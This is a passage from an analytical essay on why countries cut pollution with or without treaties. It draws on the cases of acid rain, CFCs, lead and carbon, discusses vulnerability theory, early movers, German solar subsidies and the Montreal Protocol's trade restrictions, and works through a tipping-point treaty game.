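For ozone, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta used skin cancer rates to measure vulnerability. Their later review, *National Self-interest* (2002), reports that most states behaved as predicted. The two important exceptions were West Germany, which the model classified as a dragger, and the United States, which it classified as an intermediate. Both supported large cuts by the end of the negotiations. The measure was also rough, because skin cancer has other causes and there were too few countries to separate their effects.

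The model worked less well for acid rain. It explained what the pushers did, but states in the other three groups mostly did little about sulfur in the 1980s, despite their differences. This suggests that a government would act only if cuts were cheap and there was damage at home.

A test on climate change gave an even weaker result. Ian Rowlands predicted the positions of 24 countries in 1995 from their vulnerability, which he measured by the likely effects of sea-level rise and damage to farming. He sorted the countries into three kinds of response and got 11 right. Guessing at random among the three would have got about eight right.

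Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept that governments respond to the risk they perceive, which may differ from the actual risk. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because if a state with dying lakes does nothing, a defender of the theory can always say that its government had not yet noticed. The theory is most convincing when there is separate evidence that perceptions changed before policy did, as there is for West Germany.

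### West Germany changes sides

West Germany resisted international limits on sulfur in the 1970s. In 1981 the magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a three-part series on acid rain (excerpted in German History Intersections' *Forest Dieback, Spiegel Article Series*), in which experts warned of a "time bomb" in the country's forests. The soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich predicted that the first large forests would die within five years. In June 1982, at a conference in Stockholm, the West German government came out in favor of international cuts in sulfur.

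Damage to the forests then became a central theme of the next federal election campaign, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Warnungen in den Medien vor „Waldsterben und saurem Regen“ (1983)*. The Greens entered the national parliament for the first time in March 1983. On 1 July, Helmut Kohl's conservative government brought into force an ordinance on large combustion plants, which limited the biggest to 400 milligrams of sulfur dioxide per cubic meter of exhaust. Meeting that limit usually required a scrubber. Existing plants had about five years to comply unless their owners agreed to close them. The sulfur reaching forests fell by 80 to 90 percent as a result, according to BUND Naturschutz's *Waldsterben 1.0 in den 1980er Jahren*.

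Between 1979 and 1983, West Germans came to believe that their own forests were dying, while the country's geography and the cost of scrubbers changed little. The case is therefore good evidence that the nearness of harm matters, but it is less useful as evidence that governments respond to actual damage, because the damage was much smaller than people feared.

By 1983, according to Michigan State University, 30 to 40 percent of Germany's conifers showed symptoms of disease, but relatively few trees had died. Surveyors judged a tree's health mainly by how many needles or leaves it had lost, but drought, insects and old age also cause trees to lose them. In 1992 the Finnish researcher Pekka Kauppi and colleagues reported in *Science* that the amount of living wood in Europe's forests had grown since 1971.

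BUND Naturschutz, a conservation group that took part in the campaign, credits the ordinance with saving many forests. The ordinance cannot explain why Ulrich's forecast failed, because the five years it covered ended before most of the scrubbers were running. It may still have prevented slower damage to soils. Sulfur could certainly kill trees at higher doses. Pollution from Bohemian power plants destroyed whole forests on the exposed heights of the Ore Mountains, along the border between East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

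### Where British sulfur fell

Britain refused to join the 1985 European agreement to cut sulfur emissions by 30 percent. Its environment department was willing to sign, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled it. Britain also objected to measuring the cut from 1980, because its emissions had already fallen a long way since the early 1970s and an earlier base year would have made the target easy to meet.

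Scandinavians complained that British power plants polluted their lakes and that Britain had little reason to care. The European monitoring program's figures for 1985 support only part of this complaint. *A Tale of Two Collectives*, by the economists Murdoch and Sandler, prints them in a source-receptor matrix, which shows how much of the pollution from each of 26 European countries landed in each country.

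| | Britain | West Germany | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfur emitted (tons) | 1.86 million | 1.20 million | 0.05 million |
| Landed at home | 26% | 30% | 23% |
| Landed on the other 25 countries | 20% | 37% | 16% |
| Landed elsewhere, including the sea | 55% | 33% | 62% |
| Foreign share of the sulfur landing on the country | 13% | 54% | 89% |

Britain was the largest source of the sulfur that fell on Norway, at about 21,000 tons, nearly twice the amount from Norway's own sources. But West Germany sent more sulfur to its neighbors than Britain did, and only a slightly larger share of its sulfur fell at home. If governments acted only on where their own sulfur landed, the two countries should have acted similarly.

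West Germany and Britain differed more in how much sulfur they received from abroad. More than half of the sulfur landing on West Germany came from other countries, especially East Germany, so an agreement that bound its neighbors would help its forests. Britain lies upwind of most of Europe and received little foreign sulfur, so other countries' cuts would have helped it little. It also had no scare comparable to West Germany's over its forests. Later research on fine particles implies that British sulfur was harming the lungs of people in Britain, but in 1985 the argument was about lakes and trees.

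Finland was willing to pay for pollution controls in nearby parts of Russia because much of its own pollution came from there. A government can therefore pay for cuts in another country mainly to protect its own people.

### Sulfur and nitrogen oxides

Nitrogen oxides also cause acid rain, but European countries reduced them far more slowly than sulfur. Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent (1997), in *A Tale of Two Collectives*, sought to explain why the same countries treated the two pollutants so differently. The 1994 working paper by Murdoch and Sandler gives the full data.

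By 1985 seven of the 26 countries had cut sulfur emissions by more than 30 percent from the 1980 level. By 1992 the 22 countries with usable data had cut them by an average of about 35 percent. Their nitrogen oxide emissions were on average only 1.7 percent below the 1987 level, the baseline in a separate treaty.

Nitrogen oxides tend to travel farther than sulfur. On average, 25 percent of a country's sulfur emissions landed on its own territory, compared with only about 4 percent of its nitrogen oxides. A country therefore kept much less of the benefit from cutting nitrogen oxides than from cutting sulfur.

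Murdoch and Sandler tested whether this home share explained how far each country went beyond the cuts a treaty required of it. They compared it with other possible influences:

- national income
- dependence on coal
- political freedom
- forest area
- cuts made by neighboring countries

Richer and freer countries cut their sulfur emissions more. Countries whose neighbors cut more cut less themselves, as the theory of free riding predicts. Countries also cut more if more of their sulfur fell within their own borders, but a pattern that strong would appear by chance about one time in ten. Forest area made no clear difference, which fits poorly with the theory that fear for forests drives policy.

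For nitrogen oxides, the home share had no reliable effect and the model fitted poorly. Murdoch and colleagues think this is because the model treats each country as a single decision maker. Power plants produced 47 percent of Europe's sulfur in 1980, and governments owned or regulated most of them. Vehicles produced 54 percent of the nitrogen oxides, so to cut them a government had to change what millions of drivers bought.

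The comparison is consistent with the idea that countries act on pollution that harms their own territory, but it cannot show that this was the cause, because the pollutant that travelled less far also came from fewer sources. Some of the cuts also had nothing to do with acid rain. France reduced its sulfur emissions sharply in the early 1980s largely because it was replacing oil and coal with nuclear power.

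### Skin cancer and lead in children

Rich countries took ozone depletion seriously partly because the people who would pay for cutting CFCs were largely the people at risk. Ultraviolet light can harm anyone's eyes and damages crops everywhere, but skin cancer is much more common in people with light skin. White Americans develop melanoma, the deadliest common form, at more than 20 times the rate of Black Americans. In the mid-1980s, the countries with large light-skinned populations also used most of the world's CFCs. Avoided skin cancers made up most of the benefit in American estimates of what the cuts would achieve.

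The risk from ozone depletion was also easy to picture. In May 1987 newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the interior secretary who opposed strict limits, had suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative to a treaty. Hodel said the reports misrepresented him, but the ridicule hurt his side.

With their light skin, the British were as much at risk from ozone loss as the Americans or the Scandinavians, but their government was among the most reluctant to control CFCs because it was protecting a large producer.

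Most of the harm was also distant in time. Solomon recalled, according to the MIT Office of Sustainability, that the public took ozone depletion seriously while it was still a hypothesis about the far future. American shoppers gave up CFC sprays a decade before anyone found the ozone hole. A feared disease can apparently seem close even when most cases are decades away.

Lead is harder for the theory to explain. It fell mainly on the towns where people drove, it harmed children within months, and every country could protect its own children. If control depended only on how near the harm was in space and time, leaded gasoline should have been the easiest of the four problems to control, yet controls took half a century to arrive. Few parents knew that their children were affected.

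The children with the most lead in their blood were those whose parents had the least influence. In the national survey of the late 1970s, 12 percent of young Black children had at least 30 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, compared with 2 percent of young white children. MIT News reports that Solomon credits the civil rights movement with making the public care. Times Higher Education's *Susan Solomon* cites the Young Lords, a former Puerto Rican street gang that protested about lead poisoning in New York tenements.

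Those protests were mostly about lead paint, though. They helped make childhood lead poisoning a political issue, but the catalytic converter did more to bring unleaded gasoline to the pumps. Children then benefited whether or not their parents had campaigned. The median blood lead level of American children aged one to five fell by 96 percent between 1976 and 2018, according to EPA figures that Drollette cites.

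### Personal, perceptible and practical

In *Interview with Susan Solomon* (Drollette, 2023), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Solomon says people solved these problems because each felt personal, was easy to perceive and had practical solutions. She applies this explanation to smog and pesticides as well as to ozone and lead. For example, the discovery of the insecticide DDT in mothers' milk made its use feel personal even to people far from the sprayed fields.

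Solomon's conditions are a sensible guide to winning public support, but they are weaker as an explanation of why some problems took longer than others, because she drew them mainly from problems that people had largely solved. To know whether the conditions matter, one would also have to check how often unsolved problems meet them. The conditions can also be stretched. Nobody could see ozone thinning in 1975 or feel the lead in a child's blood. "Perceptible" therefore has to include what people learned from scientists and newspapers, and by that standard climate change has been perceptible for decades.

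Solomon thinks people now perceive climate change and feel it personally, according to MIT News. If she is right, her remaining condition, that solutions be practical, must explain most of what still holds governments back.

### Who bears the harm of climate change

The people who would pay to cut carbon dioxide and the people who suffer from it overlap less than they do for the other pollutants. In the projections behind the Kyoto estimates, warming of 2.5°C cost India about eleven times as large a share of its income as it cost the United States. Poor countries tend to be hotter already, depend more on farming and have less money for sea walls and air conditioning. They have also emitted much less. According to MIT News, Solomon said in a 2012 talk that the billion people in rich countries emitted about five times as much carbon dioxide per person as the other six billion. The division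 has since become less clear, because China now emits more per person than the European Union.

The small island states fit Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's theory well. Rising seas threaten their existence, and they have pressed for strict limits from the start. But their emissions are tiny, so they can do little besides argue for those limits. India is both vulnerable and dependent on coal, which makes it an "intermediate" in the theory. The United States, which faced low projected damage and a high projected cost of cutting emissions, often behaved as a "dragger".

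The most distant victims of climate change are future generations, who cannot vote, protest or boycott products today. Some of the harm already affects living voters through heat waves, floods and fires. But West Germans who paid for scrubbers could expect less sulfur in their forests within a few years, while for voters who pay to cut carbon dioxide, the benefit is mostly a smaller rise in temperature later.

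A government's position on cutting emissions does not depend only on the damage its country faces and the cost of the cuts. The political scientist Yasuko Kawashima interviewed experts in five rich countries about their governments' policies on carbon dioxide. American experts stressed the cost of cuts, while those in the other four countries were concerned about damage from warming, much as the theory predicts. But Sprinz and Vaahtoranta report that individual political leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan had also pushed for cuts regardless of the evidence on damage or cost.

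### Cleaner air as a reason to burn less fossil fuel

Burning less coal, oil and gas to cut carbon dioxide also puts fewer fine particles into the air, so people nearby breathe cleaner air almost at once. If the main obstacle to climate policy were the distance between those who pay and those who benefit, this benefit should have done much to overcome it.

The benefit of cleaner air is large, though estimates vary widely. In 2021, Erin McDuffie and colleagues attributed about one million deaths a year to particles from burning fossil fuels. In 2023, Jos Lelieveld and colleagues estimated 5.1 million, but they also counted ozone and made different assumptions about how risk rises with exposure. In 2013, Jason West and colleagues valued the lives that cleaner air would save at $50 to $380 for each ton of carbon dioxide avoided. By their estimate, this benefit alone would exceed the cost of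 cutting emissions in 2030 and 2050.

Ian Parry, Chandara Veung and Dirk Heine of the International Monetary Fund calculated in 2014 that an average carbon price of $57.50 a ton would have been in the twenty largest emitters' own interests in 2010, counting only domestic benefits and ignoring the climate. Most of these countries had no carbon price, so they were passing up cuts whose domestic benefits would have exceeded their costs. Yet that price would have lowered their emissions by only 13.5 percent, so on this estimate local health gains can justify a useful start but would leave most carbon dioxide emissions in place.

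A government can also get much of the health benefit without cutting carbon. Scrubbers and filters remove most of the sulfur and soot from a coal plant's smoke but leave the carbon dioxide. China took this route, and its sulfur emissions fell steeply while its carbon dioxide emissions rose. Concern about air pollution can therefore lead governments to put money and attention into equipment that does nothing to slow climate change.

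India has been slow to take even that cheaper step, and in 2025 its government exempted most coal plants from installing scrubbers. Most of the people scrubbers would save live in India, and the benefit would begin within a few years. But death certificates don't attribute deaths to power plants, so the lives saved would have been harder to see than the higher price of electricity.

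## Countries that acted before any treaty

Some governments, unlike India's, have restricted a pollutant before any treaty required it, sometimes when much of the benefit went to other countries. In the simple model of free riding, an early mover gives other countries no reason to follow. In practice, early movers have sometimes changed what other countries did, though less often than their admirers think.

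### The aerosol bans of 1978

American shoppers began to give up CFC sprays before their government acted. Sunstein writes that they cut their demand for aerosols by more than half. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978) reports a somewhat smaller fall in the CFCs released from American sprays, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977.

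Oregon became the first state to ban CFC sprays in June 1975, according to NJIT's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported Molina and Rowland's theory but advised the government to postpone regulation. Federal agencies proposed a phaseout the next month anyway. The Consumer Product Safety Commission and two other agencies announced the detailed plan, which covered a third to a half of the 2.4 billion aerosol cans Americans bought each year. Most of the other cans already used different propellants.

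Sweden announced the first national ban on aerosol sprays on 23 January 1978, according to EarthSky's *Sweden went 1st in banning aerosol sprays on January 23, 1978*. The United States issued its ban in March and began applying it in October, before Sweden's was due to start in June 1979. Dugoua also dates bans in Canada, Switzerland and the other Scandinavian countries to 1978, but the EPA still described Canada's cut as voluntary that October.

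Sprays accounted for more than half of American CFC consumption in the mid-1970s. EPA (1993) credits the ban with cutting that use by about 95 percent, which reduced the country's total consumption by nearly half. But part of the drop came from shoppers and companies that had switched before the ban.

Dugoua calls the bans on CFCs in sprays "zero-cost unilateral moves". Companies already had replacements for CFCs in sprays, so the bans prompted little research on uses where CFCs were harder to replace, such as refrigeration.

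The American ban on CFC sprays was cheap, but by 1982, when estimates of future ozone loss had fallen, members of the American delegation to the international talks said they would not have imposed it in 1977 had they known what they had since learned. World production of the two main CFCs had dropped from 812,522 tonnes in 1974 to below 600,000 tonnes a year. By 1987 it was back to 806,476 tonnes, according to *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald, 1989), a report for the US Department of Energy. Growth in other countries and other uses had cancelled almost the whole reduction.

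### Europe's refusal and the stalemate of 1983 to 1985

West Germany called for a ban on CFC sprays throughout the European Community, but the other members would not agree. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) reports that in 1980 the Community instead promised to cap its capacity to make CFCs and to reduce their use in sprays by 30 percent. European factories were not running at full capacity, so the cap left them plenty of room to produce more.

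In 1983 the United States began asking other countries to join a treaty banning CFC sprays, which it had already banned at home. The treaty would have protected Americans from other countries' emissions at almost no further cost. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, so each side proposed rules it already met. A spray ban would have cost Britain more than it had cost the United States, because CFC exports earned Britain foreign currency.

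American companies at first objected to their own government's proposal because they feared it would strengthen the case for the ozone theory and lead to more controls at home. DuPont and its allies came to support equal rules across countries only in 1986, when they feared a second American ban that would not apply to their European competitors.

The talks made no progress through 1984. When American officials warned in 1985 that ozone might collapse suddenly, European leaders accused them of "scare-mongering". That March, 43 countries met in Vienna and agreed to cooperate on research and to negotiate again by 1987, but they set no limits on CFCs.

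### How a recent baseline penalizes early movers

The Montreal Protocol measured cuts from each country's 1986 level, so the United States got no credit for banning most CFC sprays in 1978. McDonald reports that sprays still accounted for 50.6 percent of the European Community's use of the two main CFCs in 1987, about the same percentage that the treaty required countries to cut by 1998. In Canada, sprays accounted for about 9 percent of all CFC use. American companies had to start their cuts with refrigerators, foams and solvents.

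Such a baseline can also tempt producers to make more of a pollutant before the treaty. Auffhammer and colleagues looked for this in CFC production from 1958 to 1987. They modeled the United States and the other main producing countries as two players, each responding to oil prices, national income and the other's output. From 1958 to 1974, each extra ton of American production was associated with 1.06 extra tons elsewhere. The figure rose to 1.69 tons in 1975–82 and 1.78 tons in 1983–87, while the American response to foreign production weakened. The researchers estimate that these changes added about 200,000 tons of CFCs in the years just before the treaty, roughly 1 percent of all the CFCs ever made.

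Auffhammer and colleagues interpret this as evidence that producers anticipated the treaty, but foreign companies taking over markets that American companies had lost would be a simpler explanation and fit their figures just as well. Nearly all of the change outside the United States came in 1975–82, before negotiators had begun to discuss binding limits in earnest. With two players and thirty yearly observations, the model cannot reliably distinguish between the two motives.

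### Whether the first CFC cuts needed a treaty

Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, argue instead that countries were willing to cut CFCs without being bound to. If each government chooses its own cut and takes everyone else's as given, theory predicts that cuts will rise almost in proportion to national income, because richer countries will buy more protection for themselves. Murdoch and Sandler found this pattern in the CFC cuts of the late 1980s, after allowing for differences in political freedom and latitude. Sunstein reports that they also found many countries cut sooner and further than the treaty required. Sandler and Murdoch (1994), in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, had already suggested that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".

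The timing weakens this argument. Governments signed the treaty in September 1987, and its first limit took effect in July 1989. A company that gave up CFCs in 1988 acted before its obligation began, but it already knew what the obligation would be. World CFC production grew by about 6 percent a year from 1983 to 1987, so there was no general decline before the signing.

Sprays are the best test of whether the cuts were voluntary, because they were the cheapest use of CFCs to change. Europe's spray makers agreed to cut their CFC use by 90 percent by the end of 1990, far ahead of the treaty's schedule, but they agreed only after governments had signed the treaty. If the cut was in Europe's own interest in 1988, it probably was in 1980 too. The stronger scientific evidence of March 1988 may explain part of the change, but purely voluntary action doesn't easily explain the eight years of refusal.

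The data are also in dispute. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, points out that many of the emission figures were outside estimates, which overstated the cuts compared with what countries reported to the UN. The method used to fill gaps in the data also seems to have created a false link between income and cuts. When he repeated the analysis with the UN figures, the predicted pattern did not hold. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, reply that policymakers could respond only to the information they had, which was the older data set. That is a fair reason to use the older data to study how governments reacted to one another, but a poor reason to use it to measure what each government did, which is the part of the claim that matters here.

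Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the Montreal Protocol affected emissions. Self-interest therefore explains the 1978 aerosol bans better than it explains the cuts that followed the treaty.

### The thirty percent club

The countries that acted early on acid rain were those that received the most pollution from abroad. Sweden hosted the first UN conference on the environment in Stockholm in 1972 and used it to present a study of how sulfur crossed borders. Norway began a large research program on acid rain the same year. The two countries persuaded the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, to measure how sulfur drifted across western Europe. The results, published in 1977, confirmed that most of the sulfur landing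 on Norway and Sweden came from elsewhere.

The Nordic countries wanted binding cuts, but Britain and West Germany refused. In 1979, European and North American governments signed a convention in Geneva that asked them only to reduce air pollution gradually and "as far as possible". But it created a permanent forum with regular meetings. After West Germany began to support binding cuts in 1982, the Nordic countries used the forum to propose that every member cut its sulfur emissions by 30 percent from their 1980 level by 1993.

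They did not wait for everyone to agree. In March 1984 ten countries met in Ottawa and pledged the cut among themselves:

- Canada
- the four Nordic countries of Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden
- Austria, France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and West Germany

Others joined the "thirty percent club", and in July 1985 twenty-one countries made the pledge binding by signing the Helsinki Protocol. Britain, the United States and Poland stayed out. The Reagan administration said it needed more research before ordering further cuts and, like Britain, wanted credit for reductions made before 1980.

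Thirty percent was a round number that enough governments would accept, and it required little of the countries that had already cut their emissions by more than that. The protocol also let a country cut either its emissions or the amount that crossed its borders. This suited the Soviet Union, which could concentrate its cuts near its western border.

Sandler and Murdoch found that the economic model that fitted the CFC cuts did not fit the sulfur cuts, which they attributed to sulfur falling unevenly. Norway's own cuts would do little for its lakes, but they strengthened its case for asking Britain to act.

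### Four ways to change another country's choice

In the earlier model, a country cuts pollution on its own if its share of the benefit, sb, exceeds the cost, c. A country that acts early can change that comparison, or the politics around it, in at least four ways.

| What the early mover does | What changes for another country |
|---|---|
| Proves that the cut is feasible | The government expects a lower or more certain cost |
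| Lowers the cost | The cost itself falls |
| Creates firms that want equal rules | The early mover presses harder for common limits |
| Shames those who hold out | Refusing carries a political price |

The American ban on CFC sprays is the clearest evidence that cuts were feasible. McDonald notes that the alternatives were well known by the late 1980s because some countries had banned these sprays in the 1970s. Yet European governments had the same information for years and did not act on it. An early ban shows that a cut is possible, but that does not help when the real objection is that a domestic producer will lose sales. Early action by other countries probably helped more with leaded gasoline, because officials in countries that switched late could see that old cars ran on unleaded fuel elsewhere.

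Like DuPont, West Germany wanted its competitors to face the same rules. Once its utilities had to install scrubbers, the government pressed for similar limits throughout the European Community so that German industry would not pay more for electricity than its competitors did. In 1988 the Community adopted a directive that required Britain to cut sulfur emissions from its large power plants by 60 percent by 2003. Germany could work through the Community because it had the power to bind its members. The United States had no such body through which to impose its spray ban on Europe.

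Shaming changes a country's mind only if it hurts more than the country gains by refusing to act. In the example of ten countries, a country that refuses to make a $10 cut saves $7, so criticism would have to hurt it by more than $7. The political scientist Marc Levy argued in 1993 that the sulfur talks made refusal more embarrassing by keeping a public tally of who had pledged what. Britain, which campaigners called "the dirty man of Europe", is the usual example. In September 1986 its government approved scrubbers for three large power stations, and Thatcher met protesters when she visited Norway that month. But research had also been persuading Britain's electricity producer that its sulfur harmed Norwegian lakes, so embarrassment may only have hastened a decision that was already likely.

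A broader test offers less support for the idea that shaming worked. In 2005 the political scientists Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova compared countries that ratified the Helsinki Protocol with those that did not. Emissions fell considerably in the ratifying countries, but the protocol had no discernible effect after the comparison accounted for those countries' willingness to cut emissions. The result leaves open whether the Nordic campaign of the 1970s had made some of them willing.

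### How Germany's solar payments lowered costs for others

The best evidence that a country that acts early can lower the cost for others comes from climate policy. A German law of 2000 required grid companies to connect anyone's solar panels and buy the electricity at a fixed price for twenty years. For new panels, that price was about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times what households paid for electricity. The grid companies recovered the money through a surcharge on electricity bills. Farmers and homeowners could borrow against the guaranteed income. Later installations earned a lower rate, which pushed manufacturers to keep cutting their costs.

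German solar capacity grew from about 0.1 gigawatts in 2000 to about 33 gigawatts in 2012, a third of the world's total. Chinese companies built large factories to supply this market, and panel prices fell by roughly four-fifths over the same period. In a 2018 study of the fall in cost, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik found that larger factories became an important cause after 2001, close behind research. A guaranteed market gives companies a reason to invest in both research and larger factories.

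Germany's share of the credit for cheaper solar panels is hard to estimate. As a rough rule, panels have become 20 percent cheaper each time the world's total capacity has doubled. By that rule, panels in 2012 would have cost only about 14 percent more if Germany had installed none and other countries had installed the same amount. That estimate is surely too low, because other countries bought panels partly because German demand had made them cheaper, and several copied the German law. The economist Todd Gerarden, who modeled the industry from 2010 to 2015, found that a subsidy in one country raises the use of solar power elsewhere because it leads manufacturers to innovate.

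Germans paid for this benefit to other countries. By 2017 the surcharge for all renewable electricity was 6.88 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly a quarter of the household price. Germany also did not keep the industry it had paid to create. Q-Cells, for a time the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012 after Chinese competitors undercut it. The spray bans had cost the early movers almost nothing, but other countries learned little from them that applied beyond sprays. Germany spent far more, and its spending helped make solar power one of the cheapest sources of electricity, even for countries with no interest in joining a climate treaty.

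### Why few countries priced carbon heavily on their own

A tax on carbon gives other countries less help and exposes domestic companies to competition from abroad. A steelmaker that pays for its emissions competes with imported steel whose maker paid nothing. If buyers switch to the imports, the country loses jobs and the emissions move abroad. Economists call it leakage when polluting production shifts from places that restrict it to places that do not.

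The spray can bans carried less risk that foreign competitors would undercut domestic companies. They applied to the product sold, so a foreign company that wanted to sell deodorant to Americans had to make it without CFCs too. American CFC producers lost sales abroad, but the companies that filled the cans did not face cheaper imports at home. A carbon tax on steel, by contrast, depends on how the steel was made, which customs officers cannot determine by inspecting it.

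Governments that taxed carbon early protected their industries. Sweden introduced a carbon tax in 1991 and two years later reduced the rate for manufacturers to a quarter of what households paid. In 1992 the European Commission proposed a Community-wide tax on carbon and energy, to take effect only if the United States and Japan adopted something similar. They did not, and the proposal failed, though Britain's opposition to any European tax also contributed. When the European Union began trading carbon allowances in 2005, it gave companies most of them for free.

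Studies of the early years of Europe's carbon market found little sign that manufacturing had moved abroad. But companies had received free allowances and the carbon price was usually low, so the studies cannot show whether manufacturing would have moved if the price had been high and there had been no free allowances.

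## Trade restrictions and payments that brought in the remaining countries

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol dealt with leakage by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. The economist Scott Barrett, whose 1994 model implied that environmental treaties rarely achieve much, thinks such restrictions can make them more effective. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) accepts that conditions for protecting the ozone layer were unusually favorable, with large benefits, modest costs and producers well placed to sell substitutes, but he argues that the problem looks easy only in hindsight.

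Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* puts more weight on national interests. Rich countries at high latitudes emitted most of the CFCs and expected most of the harm, so they had reason to cut them anyway. They needed a treaty mainly to stop other countries from starting to make the chemicals. This is largely compatible with Barrett's argument, because many of the countries that joined later may have needed a threat or a payment to make cutting CFCs worthwhile, even though the United States did not.

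### How the treaty's parts fit together

The treaty limits both production and consumption. If it limited only production, a member could close its factories and import CFCs from a country outside the treaty, and if it limited only consumption, a member could keep making CFCs for export.

From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to countries outside the treaty when calculating their consumption, according to the text in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989). A member that made 100 tons and sold 40 of them to an outsider would have recorded consumption of 60 tons in 1992 but 100 tons in 1993. Each ton sold to an outsider therefore left less of the member's allowance for its own customers.

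The 1987 version of UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* sets out the other restrictions on trade with outsiders:

- Members had to stop importing CFCs and halons from them within a year of the treaty's start in January 1989.
- Developing countries that joined could not export the chemicals to them from 1993.
- Members had three years to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and would then ban imports of those too.

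Negotiators also threatened to restrict trade in goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. Experts later found that this restriction was not feasible, and members never adopted it. A country outside the treaty could avoid the trade restrictions by showing that it met the same limits as members.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could delay each cut by ten years. This made joining cheaper but also gave them time to build CFC factories that would later be costly to close. *Who will win the ozone game?* argues that the delay made the agreement less stable.

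In 1990 governments added the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries cover developing countries' extra costs of doing without the chemicals. In the earlier example of ten countries, a country that acts alone and spends $10 on a cut gets back $3 of the benefit, while the other nine gain $27 between them. If the nine pay the first country $8, it comes out $1 ahead and they still gain $19. Rich and developing countries each have seven seats on the fund's committee, and a decision needs a majority in each group.

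### The tipping point

To see how a trade restriction can change a country's choice, consider a game from Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*. It uses tariffs rather than a ban on one chemical, but the reasoning is similar. Five countries each decide whether to join a treaty to cut pollution:

- Each country that joins gives every country, including itself, 2 points.
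- A country that stays out avoids the cost of cutting, which is worth 5 points to it.
- Free trade with another country is worth 3 points, and a tariff war with it is worth nothing.

Without any link to trade, all five trade freely and staying out always pays 3 points more than joining. Now suppose that members put tariffs on outsiders, and outsiders retaliate. If k other countries have joined, the payoffs are:

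joining = 2(k + 1) + 3k

staying out = 5 + 2k + 3(4 − k)

| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 17 |
| 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 17 | 14 |
| 4 | 22 | 13 |

A country does better to stay out if two or fewer others have joined, and to join if at least three have. The game therefore has two stable outcomes. If nobody joins, each country gets 17 points and would do worse by joining alone. If everyone joins, each gets 22 and would do worse by leaving.

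A treaty can reduce the risk of ratifying first by taking effect only when enough countries have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol required at least eleven ratifications, from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the value of such a rule with German students, who played for money in groups of five. In one version, a single player could impose the link between trade and cutting on the whole group. Nineteen of twenty groups tried it, and fifteen of those cooperated. When the researchers lowered the value of trade so that joining paid only if all four others joined, fewer than half succeeded. In another version, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it, and those players then had to cut. Groups were slower to try this version, but nearly all those that tried it succeeded. Students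 playing for at most one euro a round are a weak guide to how governments behave, but the experiment shows that a group can get stuck below a tipping point, with too few members joining to make it worthwhile for the rest.

The Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade with non-members was credible because carrying it out would have helped the members. A country that had limited its own CFC industry had good reason to keep out imports from factories that faced no limit. According to Barrett, members never had to impose the restrictions because the threat was enough to get other countries to join.

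### What brought countries in

Only 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, but eventually every country joined. In *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, Wagner (2016) used ratification dates to estimate whether one country's joining made others more or less likely to join. He found that early members led others to join, an effect that Barrett and Dannenberg attribute to the trade restrictions.

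This is the best statistical evidence for the tipping point, though it is indirect. Countries may have joined around the same time because they were all responding to the scientific findings of March 1988 or the creation of the fund in 1990. Wagner's model allows the benefit of membership to rise over time, but it uses little more than the dates when countries joined to separate that rise from the influence of other members.

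China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries had agreed to pay. The treaty had included trade restrictions since 1987, so the threat of restrictions alone had not persuaded them. Both had large home markets and could make their own CFCs, so they were less exposed to the restrictions than a small country that imported all its CFCs. Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) credits both the payments and the trade threat with bringing in reluctant countries. The payments probably mattered more for China and India, and the threat more for small importers.

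The phaseout was also cheap enough for rich countries to pay for. Contributions to the fund reached $5 billion by November 2023, after more than thirty years. Rich countries have promised to lead efforts to raise at least $300 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2035, according to Asianet Newsable's *Canada, UK Outline Climate Funding Plans as COP31 Talks Expose Divide*. That target is equivalent to about $5 billion every six days.

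### Why Kyoto and Paris have no equivalent

Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to get countries to join, make them comply and require deep cuts, all at once. Strengthening one of these tends to weaken another. For example, after the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests before they would ratify.

Under Kyoto, countries also had to impose the penalty for missing a target on themselves. A country that emitted 100 tons too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tons in the next period. But it could refuse to accept a limit for that period unless the limit was loose enough to cancel the penalty. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 25 percent above it. In 2011 it announced that it would leave the treaty, and it faced no penalty.

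World Trade Organization rules, by contrast, let the injured country punish the offender. When the United States put illegal tariffs on steel in 2002, the European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a crucial state in the coming presidential election. President Bush dropped the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

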